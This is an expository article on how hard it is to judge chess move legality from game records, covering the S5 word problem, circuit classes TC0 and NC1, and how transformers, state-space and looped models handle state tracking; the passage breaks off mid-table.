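# Judging whether a chess move is legal after a long game: permutation tracking or last-write lookup

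## What makes a chess move legal, and how games are written down

Chess is a game for two players, White and Black, who take turns moving pieces on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it follows the rules, which restrict where each piece may go. Players and computers usually store a game as a list of moves, so anyone using the list to judge whether a further move is legal must first work out where the pieces now stand. Computer scientists study how hard this is because it is a clear example of a far more general task, following a situation through a long series of changes. Chess also suits experiments because researchers can train a language model (a program that predicts the next item in a sequence of text) on game records and check each of its answers against the rules.

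How hard it is to judge a move's legality after a long game depends on the notation. One common notation gives two squares per move and almost nothing else. Judging legality from such a record can require solving a problem that, if a widely held conjecture is true, no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve at every length. Adding the name of the piece to each move removes most of the difficulty.

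Chess players count a turn by White and the reply by Black as one move. Programmers call a single player's turn a ply, so a forty-move game has about eighty plies.

### Recovering the position, then applying the rules

A legality query is a yes-or-no question about whether a move is legal after the moves in a given game record. Answering it requires recovering the position from the record and applying the rules of movement to that position. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into four tasks for a language model that must produce its own move. The model has to infer whose turn it is, represent where every piece stands, pick a piece that can legally move, and move it legally. The first two tasks recover the position from the record, and the last two apply the rules to it.

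Under the International Chess Federation's *Laws of Chess* (FIDE, 2022), a move is legal when it meets every relevant requirement in nine articles. A bishop moves along a diagonal, a rook along a rank (row) or file (column), and a queen along any of these, and none of them may jump over another piece. A knight jumps to one of the nearest squares that is not on its own rank, file or diagonal. A king steps to an adjoining square. Pawns advance straight ahead onto empty squares and capture diagonally, and a pawn that reaches the far rank becomes a queen, rook, bishop or knight. No piece may land on a piece of its own colour, and no move may leave the mover's own king under attack. Two special moves, castling and en passant, also depend on a few facts about earlier play.

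Letters from a to h name the files, starting at White's left, and numbers from 1 to 8 name the ranks, starting at White's side. Toshniwal and colleagues give the example of a position after three moves by each player, with a white bishop on f1, a white pawn on g2 and an open diagonal from f1 to a6. The bishop may move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. It may not move to g1, because no diagonal joins the two squares, or to g2, because White's own pawn is there. Someone who had not seen any of the game could judge all these moves by looking at the board.

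Once the position is known, checking whether a move is legal takes the same amount of work at ply 400 as at ply 10. Each of the board's 64 squares is always in one of thirteen states, either empty or occupied by one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours. Checking an ordinary move means looking at its start and end squares, at no more than six squares between them, and then at the lines and knight jumps that lead to the mover's king. Any increase in difficulty as the game gets longer must therefore come from recovering the position.

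"Position" here means slightly more than the arrangement of the pieces. It also covers the side to move, the castling rights that remain and any en passant capture now possible. Chess software usually stores all this in Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN, a single line of text with six fields. David Forsyth, a Scottish newspaper journalist, designed the original in the nineteenth century, and Steven Edwards extended it for computers. *PGN Reference*, the specification of a text format for exchanging games, gives this line for the position after White's pawn goes to e4, Black's pawn to c5 and White's knight to f3:

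`rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

The first field lists the ranks from the eighth down to the first, separated by slashes. Capital letters stand for white pieces, lowercase letters for black pieces, and digits for runs of empty squares. For example, "5N2" is a rank with five empty squares, a white knight and two more empty squares. The "b" means that Black is to move, and "KQkq" means that both players still have the right to castle on either side. The dash means that the last ply was not a two-square pawn advance, so no en passant capture is available. The last two numbers give the number of plies since the last pawn move or capture (1) and the number of the current full move (2).

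A reader who has a position's FEN line can judge whether any next move is legal without the game record. The line's count of plies since the last capture or pawn move matters only for the rules on draws. FEN omits the history of earlier positions, which is needed to settle a draw by repetition, as Walker and Lyons point out in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (2026).

### One opening in three notations

An appendix to FIDE's *Laws* prints a sample game in a short and a long form. Here are its first nine plies in those two forms and in the two-square form that chess programs use.

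| Notation | The same nine plies | What a move leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Two-square (UCI) | e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 g8f6 d2d4 e5d4 e4e5 f6e4 d1d4 | The piece that moves, and whether it captures anything |
| Full (long algebraic) | e2-e4 e7-e5 Ng1-f3 Ng8-f6 d2-d4 e5xd4 e4-e5 Nf6-e4 Qd1xd4 | The kind of piece captured |
| Standard (SAN) | e4 e5 Nf3 Nf6 d4 exd4 e5 Ne4 Qxd4 | The kind of piece captured, and most or all of the origin square |

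Two-square notation is also called UCI, after the Universal Chess Interface, a protocol for chess programs. It gives the origin square and then the destination, and it names a piece only when a pawn promotes, as in e7e8q, where the pawn becomes a queen. In the full and standard forms, a capital letter names the piece that moves (N is the knight, since K is the king), and a move without one is a pawn move. None of the three notations marks the mover's colour, but readers can tell it from the order of play. In a game from the usual starting position, White makes the odd-numbered plies and Black the even ones.

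Suppose someone asks what stands on e4 after these nine plies. In full notation, the eighth ply alone, Nf6-e4, shows that it is a black knight. The two-square entry f6e4 shows only that whatever stood on f6 is now on e4. An earlier entry, g8f6, shows that the piece came from g8. No ply before that one touched g8, so the piece is the black knight that starts the game there. Identifying it takes two entries here, but can take many more in a long game.

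Standard notation instead usually omits the square the piece left. Ne4 shows that a knight moved, but to find out which square is now empty, a reader must look for a black knight that could have reached e4. Black has knights on f6 and b8 before the move, and only the one on f6 can reach e4. When two pieces of the same kind could make the move, writers add part of the origin square. White's ninth move in the sample game is Nbd2, with a "b" for the b-file, because the knight on f3 could also have gone to d2.

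FIDE's printing of the game contains an error. White's eighth move is Qe3+ in the short form but Qd4d3 in the long form, which puts the queen on a different square. Both moves are legal, and every later move in the record is legal after either one. A reader who checked only for legality would not notice that the two records describe different positions.

### State tracking and the depth of circuits

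Recovering a chess position is a case of state tracking, which means working out a system's current state from its starting state and a list of changes. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a minimal example of a room with one light switch. Each entry in the list either flips the switch or does nothing, and the task is to work out whether the light ends up on. Anyone can do this by going through the list in order. It is harder to determine how much of the work can be done at the same time, which theorists do by studying circuits.

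A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines some bits into one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. Depth corresponds to running time, since gates that don't depend on one another can work at once. A single circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every input length n and ask how depth grows with n. They also require the size to stay polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, because otherwise a circuit could contain a table of all the answers.

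Circuits in the class AC0 keep the same depth as the input grows. They use AND, OR and NOT gates, and each AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. Such circuits are good at searching. For example, they can find the last 1 in a string of bits by using a gate at each position to check whether its own bit is 1 and all later bits are 0. A longer string needs more gates but no more depth. However, theorists proved in the early 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot count well enough to decide whether the number of 1s in a string is odd, which is the light-switch problem.

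TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1. These gates are enough for the light switch. "At least k" together with "not at least k + 1" means "exactly k", so a circuit can test every odd value of k at once and take the OR of the results. The depth is again the same for every n.

NC1 restricts each gate to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of n, so each doubling of the input adds only a constant number of levels. Everything in AC0 is in TC0, and everything in TC0 is in NC1.

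### Five objects and a list of swaps

The most important state-tracking problem for chess records involves no chess. S5 is the mathematicians' name for the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. In the S5 word problem, the input is a list of such rearrangements, or permutations, and the task is to find where the objects end up after all of them, in order. Take five balls in five numbered places and three swaps, adapted from an example that Merrill and colleagues give:

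| Step | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| Swap places 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| Swap places 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |

Ball E finishes in place 3. If places 3 and 5 were swapped before places 1 and 3, it would finish in place 1. The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs does not solve the problem.

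One way to save time is to combine the first permutation with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on down the list, all at once. This leaves a list half as long with the same overall effect. Repeating the procedure leaves a single permutation, after ten rounds for a list of 1,024. Combining two permutations takes one lookup in a fixed table of 120 by 120 entries, so a small circuit of fixed size can do it, and the whole procedure is in NC1.

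David Barrington proved in 1989 that the problem is also as hard as anything in NC1, because a very simple conversion turns any other problem in NC1 into it. Since the problem itself belongs to NC1, it is called NC1-complete. The proof uses shuffles of five objects to imitate logic. A particular cyclic shuffle of all five objects stands for "true", and no movement stands for "false". To compute "x and y", one performs the shuffle for x, then the shuffle for y, then undoes x, then undoes y. If either is false, the remaining shuffles cancel and every object ends where it started. If both are true, and the two shuffles are well chosen, the result is another cyclic shuffle of all five, which can serve as "true" for the next gate. Each level of logic makes the list of shuffles about four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a list of polynomial length.

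Five is the smallest number of objects for which this works. Barrington's theorem covers every finite non-solvable group. A group is a set of reversible operations that one can combine, and non-solvable roughly means that the order of operations still matters however deeply one nests the construction. With four objects, order eventually stops mattering, and TC0 circuits can solve the word problem.

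If TC0 circuits could solve the S5 word problem, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Merrill and colleagues say it is widely conjectured that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. They note that theorists had not shown any problem solvable in polynomial time to be outside TC0 without some such assumption.

The many AI-produced proofs of 2026 do not seem to have settled whether TC0 and NC1 are different. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists forty families of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, and none of their titles reports a separation of the two classes. In November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP. Fortnow called it a major result, but wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that its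 techniques are not strong enough to separate traditional complexity classes.

### What this means for transformers

The transformer, the design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text collects a weighted sum of information from other positions. Threshold circuits can add a long list of numbers at constant depth, so they can also reproduce one layer, or a fixed number of layers, at constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer that answers in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps, can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Together with Barrington's theorem, this result implies that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer solves the S5 word problem at every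 length.

Merrill and colleagues tested for the effect by training models on lists drawn from the 60 permutations of five objects that can be made with an even number of swaps, a group that Barrington's theorem also covers. They recorded the fewest layers a model needed to pass 90 per cent accuracy. Transformers needed more layers as the lists grew longer, while a recurrent network, which updates a stored state after each item, needed only one layer at every length tested. The transformers also needed more layers for a different group of 60 elements whose word problem does have TC0 circuits. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether transformers cannot express a solution for that group or merely fail to learn one. Either way, a model's trouble with long lists is weak evidence that the problem lies outside TC0.

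These theorems all concern inputs that grow without limit, and none of them settles what happens in a particular game. For records of up to 300 plies, some circuit of fixed depth gives every correct answer, and a transformer with enough layers may be able to do the same. The required depth also rises slowly. Merging in pairs takes seven rounds for 128 permutations and eight for 256. The draw rules eventually end every tournament game, but Merrill and colleagues set those rules aside when they apply the theory to chess. A transformer that judged every eighty-ply game correctly would not contradict the theory, which, if the conjecture holds, rules out a transformer with a fixed number of layers that stays correct however long the record becomes.

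## Moves written as two squares: how piece shuffles encode permutations

Merrill and colleagues proved that a game record can contain the S5 word problem if its moves are written in two-square notation, even though chess pieces must obey rules that balls in numbered places do not. They showed how to turn any list of permutations of five objects into a sequence of legal chess moves, so working out the final position also solves the word problem.

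Their version of the chess problem takes a starting position and a list of moves, each written as two squares. The output is the whole board after the last move, or a special "null" answer if any move was illegal. They ignore the draw rules, which would end such a repetitive game early.

### A rook among four queens

Black has a rook on a8 and queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. The five pieces stand for the five objects, and the five squares for the places they can occupy. The queens all look the same, so the final board shows only where the object represented by the rook has gone, but knowing that is enough.

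White needs something harmless to do between Black's moves. One arrangement that works is to put White's king on a1 behind pawns on a2, b2 and c2, and have it step to b1 and back. Black's king can stand out of the way on h7. With Black to move, the FEN line is:

`rqqqq3/7k/8/8/8/8/PPP5/K7 b - - 0 1`

The pawns block every file and diagonal that leads to a1 or b1. A rook or queen could still attack White's king along the first rank, but Black's pieces always stay on the sixth rank or above. White's king and pawns are too far away to threaten Black's king, so neither side ever has to answer a check.

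Merrill and colleagues swap the pieces on a8 and c8 in twelve plies. Black moves first here, so Black's moves are the odd-numbered ones.

| Plies | Black's move | White's move | Piece that began on a8 | Piece that began on c8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | a8a7 | a1b1 | a7 | c8 |
| 3–4 | c8c6 | b1a1 | a7 | c6 |
| 5–6 | a7c7 | a1b1 | c7 | c6 |
| 7–8 | c6a6 | b1a1 | c7 | a6 |
| 9–10 | c7c8 | a1b1 | c8 | a6 |
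| 11–12 | a6a8 | b1a1 | c8 | a8 |

All six of Black's moves run along a rank or a file, and any squares in between are empty. Rooks and queens can both move like this, so the sequence is legal whether the rook starts on a8, the rook starts on c8, or both pieces are queens. The moves have to be legal in every case because whoever translates the permutations into moves does not know where the rook will be by the hundredth swap, since finding that out is the problem itself. A diagonal move would be illegal for the rook, and in a legal record it would show that the piece is a queen.

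The same pattern swaps any two of the five pieces. One moves down to the seventh rank and the other to the sixth, they pass each other on those ranks, and each moves up to the square the other left. The remaining three stay on the eighth rank, out of the way.

### From swaps to the word problem

Any permutation of five objects takes at most four swaps, so 48 plies are always enough to encode one. Permutations that need fewer swaps can be padded to the same length with twelve-ply stretches in which Black's king goes from h7 to h8 and back three times. The translation then needs only a table of 120 entries, one for each permutation, and it can convert all the items in the list independently and in parallel. This is an NC0 reduction, meaning that each bit of the output depends on a fixed number of bits of the input. Because the translation takes so little computation, the difficulty of the word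 problem must carry over to the chess problem.

The full word problem is to find where all five objects end up, but the rook's position gives the location of only one. Merrill and colleagues therefore use a yes-or-no version, which is to decide whether the first object has returned to the first place. This version is just as hard because Barrington's construction always ends either with a cyclic shuffle that moves all five objects or with no movement, so the position of any one object shows which outcome occurred. On the chessboard, the question is whether the rook is back on a8.

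### One legality query in place of a whole board

The published proof requires a complete board as output, but a legality query has a yes-or-no answer. The proof can be adapted by asking whether Black may play a8b7 after the last block of moves, when it is Black's turn, the five pieces are back on a8 to e8, and b7 is empty.

The move a8b7 is a single diagonal step, so it is legal if a queen stands on a8 and illegal if the rook does. No other rule forbids it, because b7 is empty and White has nothing that could attack Black's king. A correct answer to this one query therefore solves the yes-or-no version of the word problem, with "illegal" meaning that the first object is back in its original position.

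The reduction still works if every game must start from the standard position. Merrill and colleagues remark that their position could arise in a standard game, and so could the one above, in which Black has promoted three pawns to queens. Every record can begin with the same moves leading to that position, however strange they are. Because the number of these moves is fixed, they don't affect how the difficulty grows as records get longer.

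After every ply, a reader can easily tell whose turn it is and which squares are occupied, and every move in the record is legal. The only unknown is which of five pieces is the rook, and whether a8b7 is legal depends on that.

The encoding takes many moves, so a game record of ordinary length can contain only a short word problem. A game of eighty plies has room for only six of the twelve-ply swaps. Neighbouring pieces can change places in eight plies (a8a7, b8a8, a7b7 and b7b8, with White's king moves in between), so ten of those swaps fit.

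### Why the problem is no harder than NC1

The reduction shows that judging legality from a two-square record is at least as hard as the S5 word problem. It is also no harder, because chess has a finite number of positions. Each of the 64 squares has 13 possible contents, which gives about 2 × 10^71 arrangements. The side to move, the castling rights and the en passant possibilities multiply that by a few hundred at most.

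So a finite automaton can follow the game. A finite automaton is an idealised machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table. Here the symbols are the two-square moves, and the states are the positions, plus one extra state for records that contain an illegal move. Once the automaton has read the record, one more lookup determines whether any given move is legal.

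The work can be done in parallel by replacing each move in the record with a table that lists the position after the move for every possible position before it. The tables for two neighbouring moves combine into one table of the same size that covers both. Merging the tables in pairs, as with the permutations in the previous section, leaves a single table after a logarithmic number of rounds. Each merge takes a circuit of fixed size, so the problem is in NC1. Together with the reduction, this makes chess state tracking in two-square notation NC1-complete, as Merrill and colleagues conclude.

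Nobody could build tables with 10^71 rows, but the argument only needs them to have a fixed size. If the record is known to be legal, a table of 64 rows covers most moves. Each row records which square the piece now on a given square came from, or that the square is now empty. For the twelve-ply swap, the row for a8 contains "c8", the row for c8 contains "a8", and every other row is unchanged. Combining two such tables takes 64 lookups. Promotion also requires recording the new piece, and castling and en passant need separate treatment because they change more than two squares.

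### Moves that copy an unknown piece

A programmer might read the entry a7c7 as an instruction to copy whatever is on a7 to c7 and then clear a7. If the entry doesn't name the piece, a reader must identify it by tracing it back through earlier copies, as with the knight on e4 in the sample game.

Merrill and colleagues give two other examples with this structure: a line of Python code that swaps two items of a list, and a story in which Alice and Carl trade coins. Each text identifies the places or owners but not the things exchanged. The wording matters outside chess too. They point out that Kim and Schuster's test of how well language models follow objects through a text is not NC1-complete in its original format, although the coin story is.

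Suppose the game above continues after the first twelve plies with c8c7. To identify the piece now on c7, a reader can work backwards:

- Ply 13, c8c7, brought it from c8.
- The last arrival on c8 before that was at ply 9, c7c8, from c7.
- The last arrival on c7 before ply 9 was at ply 5, a7c7, from a7.
- The last arrival on a7 before ply 5 was at ply 1, a8a7, from a8.

Nothing had arrived on a8 before ply 1, so the piece is the rook that started there. The trace took four hops, one for each move the piece had made. The shapes of the moves aren't enough to identify the piece without the trace, since a queen could have made all four. In an ordinary game a move's shape is sometimes enough, because only a knight can go from g1 to f3.

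Each hop seems to need the result of the one before, but there is a faster way. Begin by linking every entry in the record to the entry that last moved the same piece. These lookups do not depend on one another, so they can all happen at once. Then replace every link with the link found at its target, again for all entries at once, so that each link reaches twice as far back. For the rook's four moves, this gives:

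| Ply | Entry | First link | After one doubling | After two doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | c8c7 | ply 9 | ply 5 | a8 at the start |
| 9 | c7c8 | ply 5 | ply 1 | a8 at the start |
| 5 | a7c7 | ply 1 | a8 at the start | a8 at the start |
| 1 | a8a7 | a8 at the start | a8 at the start | a8 at the start |

Two rounds of doubling cover four hops, six cover 64 and ten cover 1,024, so k hops take about log2 k rounds. In an eighty-ply game each player makes forty moves, so no piece can move more than forty times, and six rounds are always enough.

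Transformers can learn to do this. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task with the same structure on strings of letters. Each hop goes from a letter to its previous occurrence in the string, then reads the letter that follows. The first hop starts from the last letter of the string, and each later hop starts from the letter just read. In "baebcabebdea", one hop leads from the final "a" to "b", and a second leads to "c". They proved that a transformer can make k hops with ⌊log2 k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down, so four layers are enough for four hops. They also showed that depth has to grow in proportion to log k in transformers of modest width, assuming a standard conjecture about how quickly parallel computers can tell one large cycle from two smaller ones.

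The trained models behaved much as the formula predicts. On strings of 100 letters, four layers were enough for up to four hops, five layers for eight, and six layers for sixteen. The models' attention patterns also resembled the intermediate steps of the doubling method.

Sanford and colleagues also proved that a recurrent network needs either at least k layers or a very large stored state to do this task. Their result concerns strings whose alphabet can grow with their length, so it does not contradict the success of recurrent networks on permutations. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so a recurrent network can keep the contents of all of them in its state and update them move by move, without tracing anything back.

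The problem becomes hard only when the number of hops can grow. If the limit is three, for example, a circuit could test every combination of three entries in the record in parallel. There are at most as many combinations as the cube of the record's length, so the circuit stays polynomial in size and fixed in depth. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) places the letter task with one, two or three hops in AC0 for this kind of reason. In the paper's experiments, however, four-layer transformers trained on the task handled one hop as the strings grew longer, but not two or three.

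That is worse than the four hops the earlier four-layer models managed. The newer experiment used strings of up to 256 letters and training sets of at most 65,536 examples. Sanford and colleagues had also trained each of their models on a mixture of zero to sixteen hops, and the easy cases may have helped the models learn the harder ones. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do and found that the theories predicted failure much more reliably than success. A proof that some setting of a network's weights solves a problem does not mean that training will find that setting.

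### The depth that different architectures needed

In the experiment from the previous section, Merrill and colleagues counted the layers that models needed to compose permutations from A5, a group of 60 permutations. After each permutation in a list, a model had to output the combined effect of all those so far. An answer counted as correct only if every output was right. To help the models learn how two permutations combine, the training data always included all 3,600 pairs.

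The experiment covered three state-space models as well as transformers and a recurrent network. A state-space model carries a state along the sequence, as a recurrent network does, but updates it only by multiplying it by a matrix and adding the new input, which makes training easier to parallelize. The designers of these models had hoped to keep the recurrent network's ability to track a changing situation.

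| Architecture | How it carries information forward | Layers needed on A5 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention to earlier items, with no stored state | More as the list grows |
| S4 | State multiplied by the same matrix at every step | More as the list grows |
| Mamba | State multiplied by a diagonal matrix that depends on the input | More as the list grows |
| IDS4 | State multiplied by a full matrix that depends on the input | One |
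| Recurrent network | State updated by a non-linear function | One |

S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer and often needed fewer, but their depth grew too. Merrill and colleagues proved that both designs, like transformers, can solve only problems in TC0. S4 multiplies its state by the same matrix for every item. Mamba's matrix varies, but it is diagonal, so it only scales each number in the state separately. Scalings have the same effect in any order, but the result of composing permutations can depend on their order. Merrill and colleagues made one change to S4 to build IDS4, which can use a different full matrix for each permutation, so multiplying the matrices composes the permutations directly.

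Some later architectures have the same problem. *Structured Linear CDEs* (2025) reports that DeltaProduct, whose matrices are more complex than Mamba's, still needed four layers for A5 lists of length 20.

### Letting depth grow with the record

A transformer can overcome the limits of fixed depth if it gains a few layers each time the list doubles in length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that such a transformer can simulate any finite automaton. Their construction, called a looped transformer, repeats one block of eight layers about log2 n times for an input of length n, then applies nine more layers. Since the weights stay the same at every length, a single trained block could in principle handle records of any length.

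If the layers may all differ, the total falls to 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5, where the brackets now mean rounding up. With one symbol per ply, that gives 33 layers for an 80-ply record and 41 for a 300-ply record. Merrill and Sabharwal say in their introduction that 32 layers are enough for inputs of length 107, but they leave out the rounding. With rounding, the formula guarantees that 32 layers are enough only up to length 64.

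These figures cover only depth. A chess automaton has so many states that a network built by the general recipe would be too wide to build in practice. But for the rook and queens, the network would only have to distinguish the 120 arrangements of five pieces.

*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) extends log-depth results beyond finite automata to languages with nested structure, such as matched brackets, provided the input has enough blank padding. In its experiments, though, looping and padding helped only modestly.

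Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how much depth ordinary transformers need in practice. They trained models with six to 24 layers on 100 million A5 lists and, for each depth, recorded the greatest list length at which the best model was at least 95 per cent accurate. The results lay close to the line d = 4.8 log2 n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers and n is the length of the list. Each doubling of the list required nearly five more layers, close to the four in the formula. According to this line, six layers can handle about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310.

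Widening the network helped far less. With six layers, doubling the width added only about seven permutations to the list. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of roughly 2^49 to match the 24-layer one. This agrees with the paper's proof that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length.

It is less certain that depth must grow as fast as the logarithm. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) states that it must unless TC0 and NC1 are equal. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that a difference between the two classes would only show that no fixed depth is enough. A slower rate of growth might still be enough.

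### What trained models do with the extra depth

Ordinary transformers seem to find the pairwise merging method by themselves. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) examined language models trained to compose permutations and found two methods. Some models merged stretches of the list, much as in the NC1 argument. Others first computed whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then merged stretches to choose among the rest.

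Looped transformers tend to learn a slower method. Zhang and colleagues trained them on similar lists and measured how much of the list the model had solved after each pass through the block. The solved part grew by a fixed number of items per pass, so the number of passes needed grew in proportion to the list's length, not its logarithm. Models trained with one pass per item advanced one item per pass, and models trained with half as many passes advanced about two. Even when given the position information that a logarithmic method would need, the models still worked through the list in order.

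Their results also suggest another reason why S5 is hard for trained models. Both A5 and S5 are NC1-complete, yet looped models learned A5 in 8 of 22 training runs and never learned S5 under the usual schedule of gradually lengthening lists. The small models were already stuck on lists of two. S5 has 14,400 pairs of permutations to learn, four times as many as A5. When Zhang and colleagues made the models master the pairs before seeing longer lists, all ten runs on S5 succeeded. A model can therefore fail on S5 simply because it has not learned the table for combining two permutations. This does not contradict the circuit theory, because the models' effective depth grew with the list.

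*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in a task closer to tracing a chess piece. Models were given a cycle of 16 numbered points as a shuffled list of links and had to report which point lies a given number of hops from a starting point. A four-layer block repeated eight times learned the task in all five runs. An ordinary 32-layer transformer, with eight times as many parameters, failed in all five under the same training settings but succeeded in four with a lower learning rate. So the ordinary model could represent a solution but was harder to train.

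Most of the looped models that Sesodia and colleagues examined took about one hop per pass when they had enough passes, and several hops per pass when they did not. To check that a model was using its intermediate results, the researchers replaced its internal state partway through a run with the state from another run that had started at a different point. The model then usually completed the other run's walk. On a cycle of 32 points, where the longest walks take fifteen steps, even the looped models did poorly, and the best of three runs learned only the first six hops.

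A more direct remedy is to give the transformer a recurrent connection, so that it can use what it computed at one item when processing the next. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) divides eight layers between an ordinary transformer and a recurrent part. After training on lists of up to 32 swaps of five objects, the version with four layers in each part reached 97 per cent accuracy on lists of 256. An ordinary eight-layer transformer scored 0.85 per cent, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible arrangements.

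When one version's feedback passed information forward only once every four items, its accuracy on 64 swaps fell from 100 per cent to about 20 per cent. It still scored 99 per cent at the same length on the light-switch problem, where order makes no difference.

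## Moves that name the piece and both squares: last-write lookups

A move in full notation determines what is on two squares. Nf6-e4 puts a knight on e4 and leaves f6 empty, whatever was on either square before. To find out what is on a square now, a reader needs only the last move that started or ended there. The square is empty if that move started there, and holds the piece named in the move if it ended there. If no move has started or ended on the square, it still holds whatever it held at the start of the game.

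The same rule can be a formula. Let s be a square, p a piece such as a black knight, and i and j the numbers of plies in the record:

`holds(s, p) ⇔ ∃i [ puts(i, s, p) ∧ ∀j > i ¬touches(j, s) ] ∨ [ starts(s, p) ∧ ∀j ¬touches(j, s) ]`

Square s holds piece p if some ply i put p on s and no later ply touched s, or if p started on s and no ply touched s. Likewise, s is empty if some ply i moved a piece off s and no later ply touched s, or if s started empty and no ply touched it. A promotion such as e7-e8Q counts as putting a queen on e8.

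Here is the sample game from the first section, extended to twelve plies:

`e2-e4 e7-e5 Ng1-f3 Ng8-f6 d2-d4 e5xd4 e4-e5 Nf6-e4 Qd1xd4 d7-d5 e5xd6 Ne4xd6`

| Square | Plies that touched it | Last of these | Contents now |
|---|---|---|---|
| d4 | 5, 6, 9 | Qd1xd4 | White queen |
| e4 | 1, 7, 8, 12 | Ne4xd6 | Empty |
| h1 | None | None | White rook, from the start |

Once the queen has arrived on d4, it doesn't matter that a white pawn reached that square at ply 5, that a black pawn captured it there at ply 6, or how the queen got to d1. Each answer takes one lookup, however often the pieces have moved.

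### From the formula to a circuit

The formula belongs to first-order logic, which allows statements about "some ply" or "every ply" but not about sets of plies. Any fixed first-order formula over a list translates into a circuit of fixed depth. "There is" becomes an OR gate with one input for each ply, and "for every" becomes an AND gate. For each square and piece, the circuit has one AND gate per ply, which checks that this ply put the piece there and that no later ply touched the square. An OR gate combines the results. With 64 squares, twelve pieces (six kinds in two colours) and eighty plies, the circuit needs 61,440 of these AND gates. A longer record requires more gates, and gates with more inputs, but the depth stays the same. Recovering the piece placement from full notation is therefore in AC0, a class of fixed-depth circuits that can check whether any item in a list meets a condition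 but cannot count how many do.

The colour of the piece moved depends on whether the ply's number is odd or even. A formula that can only tell which of two plies came first cannot express this. A circuit avoids the problem because each of its inputs belongs to a fixed ply, so its designer knows which player made the move. Treating White's move and Black's reply as a single entry also works.

Checking a queried move against the recovered position adds a fixed number of gates, not counting those needed for castling and en passant rights, which depend on earlier moves. The circuit can also test whether the record is legal by computing the position before every ply in parallel and checking each move against the position before it. This catches any illegal record because the position computed before the first illegal move is correct, so the check on that move fails.

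### The writes a move does not spell out

After the twelve plies, d5 is empty, but the formula gives a black pawn there because the last entry that includes d5 is d7-d5. White replied to that move with e5xd6, an en passant capture, in which the capturing pawn lands on the square the enemy pawn has just passed over and the enemy pawn is removed from the square beyond it.

Some writers add "e.p." to an en passant capture, but a reader can identify the capture without it. When a pawn goes from d7 to d5 in one ply, d6 must be empty. Pawns move diagonally only to capture, so a white pawn that goes from e5 to d6 on the next ply can only be capturing en passant. The formula therefore needs to include that ply i also empties square s if ply i − 1 was a two-square pawn advance to s and ply i moved a pawn diagonally to the square in between. Checking this requires looking at two neighbouring entries,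 which adds only constant depth.

Castling changes four squares. Full notation writes it as 0-0 on the king's side and 0-0-0 on the queen's side. Neither entry names the squares, but the entry and the player's colour together determine all four. When White plays 0-0, the king goes from e1 to g1 and the rook from h1 to f1. When White plays 0-0-0, the king goes from e1 to c1 and the rook from a1 to d1. Black's moves are the same on the eighth rank.

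These cases are harder in two-square notation. The entry e1g1 may be a king castling, or a rook or queen sliding along the first rank. The pair d7d5 and e5d6 may be an en passant capture or two queen moves. A reader has to identify the piece to know how many squares have changed.

### Why the S5 encoding breaks down

The reduction in the previous section used a fixed string of moves for each permutation, regardless of where the rook was. In full notation, the string's first move, a8a7, becomes Ra8-a7 if the piece is the rook and Qa8-a7 if it is a queen. To choose the piece letters for the hundredth permutation, whoever writes the record must know where the first 99 have taken the rook, which requires solving the S5 word problem first.

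The finished record would then show where the rook is. The rook stands on the square where the last black entry beginning with R ends, or is still on a8 if there is no such entry.

Merrill and colleagues restrict their hardness result to two-square notation and remark in a footnote that standard notation may make tracking easier. With full notation, no AC0 circuit can encode lists of permutations as game records, however clever the encoding. Connecting such a circuit to the lookup circuit would solve the S5 word problem in AC0. That is impossible because the light-switch problem, which AC0 circuits cannot solve, is a special case of the S5 word problem, with each flip written as a swap of places 1 and 2. This argument doesn't rely on the unproved conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

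### Naming a value and copying one

Assignments in a program differ in the same way. The statement `x = 4` gives the new value, while `x = y` copies a value that the reader may have to find elsewhere. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems into four levels along these lines, and chess has problems at each level.

| Kind of update | Example in code | Example in chess | Circuits |
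|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | A castling right, which never returns once lost | AC0 |
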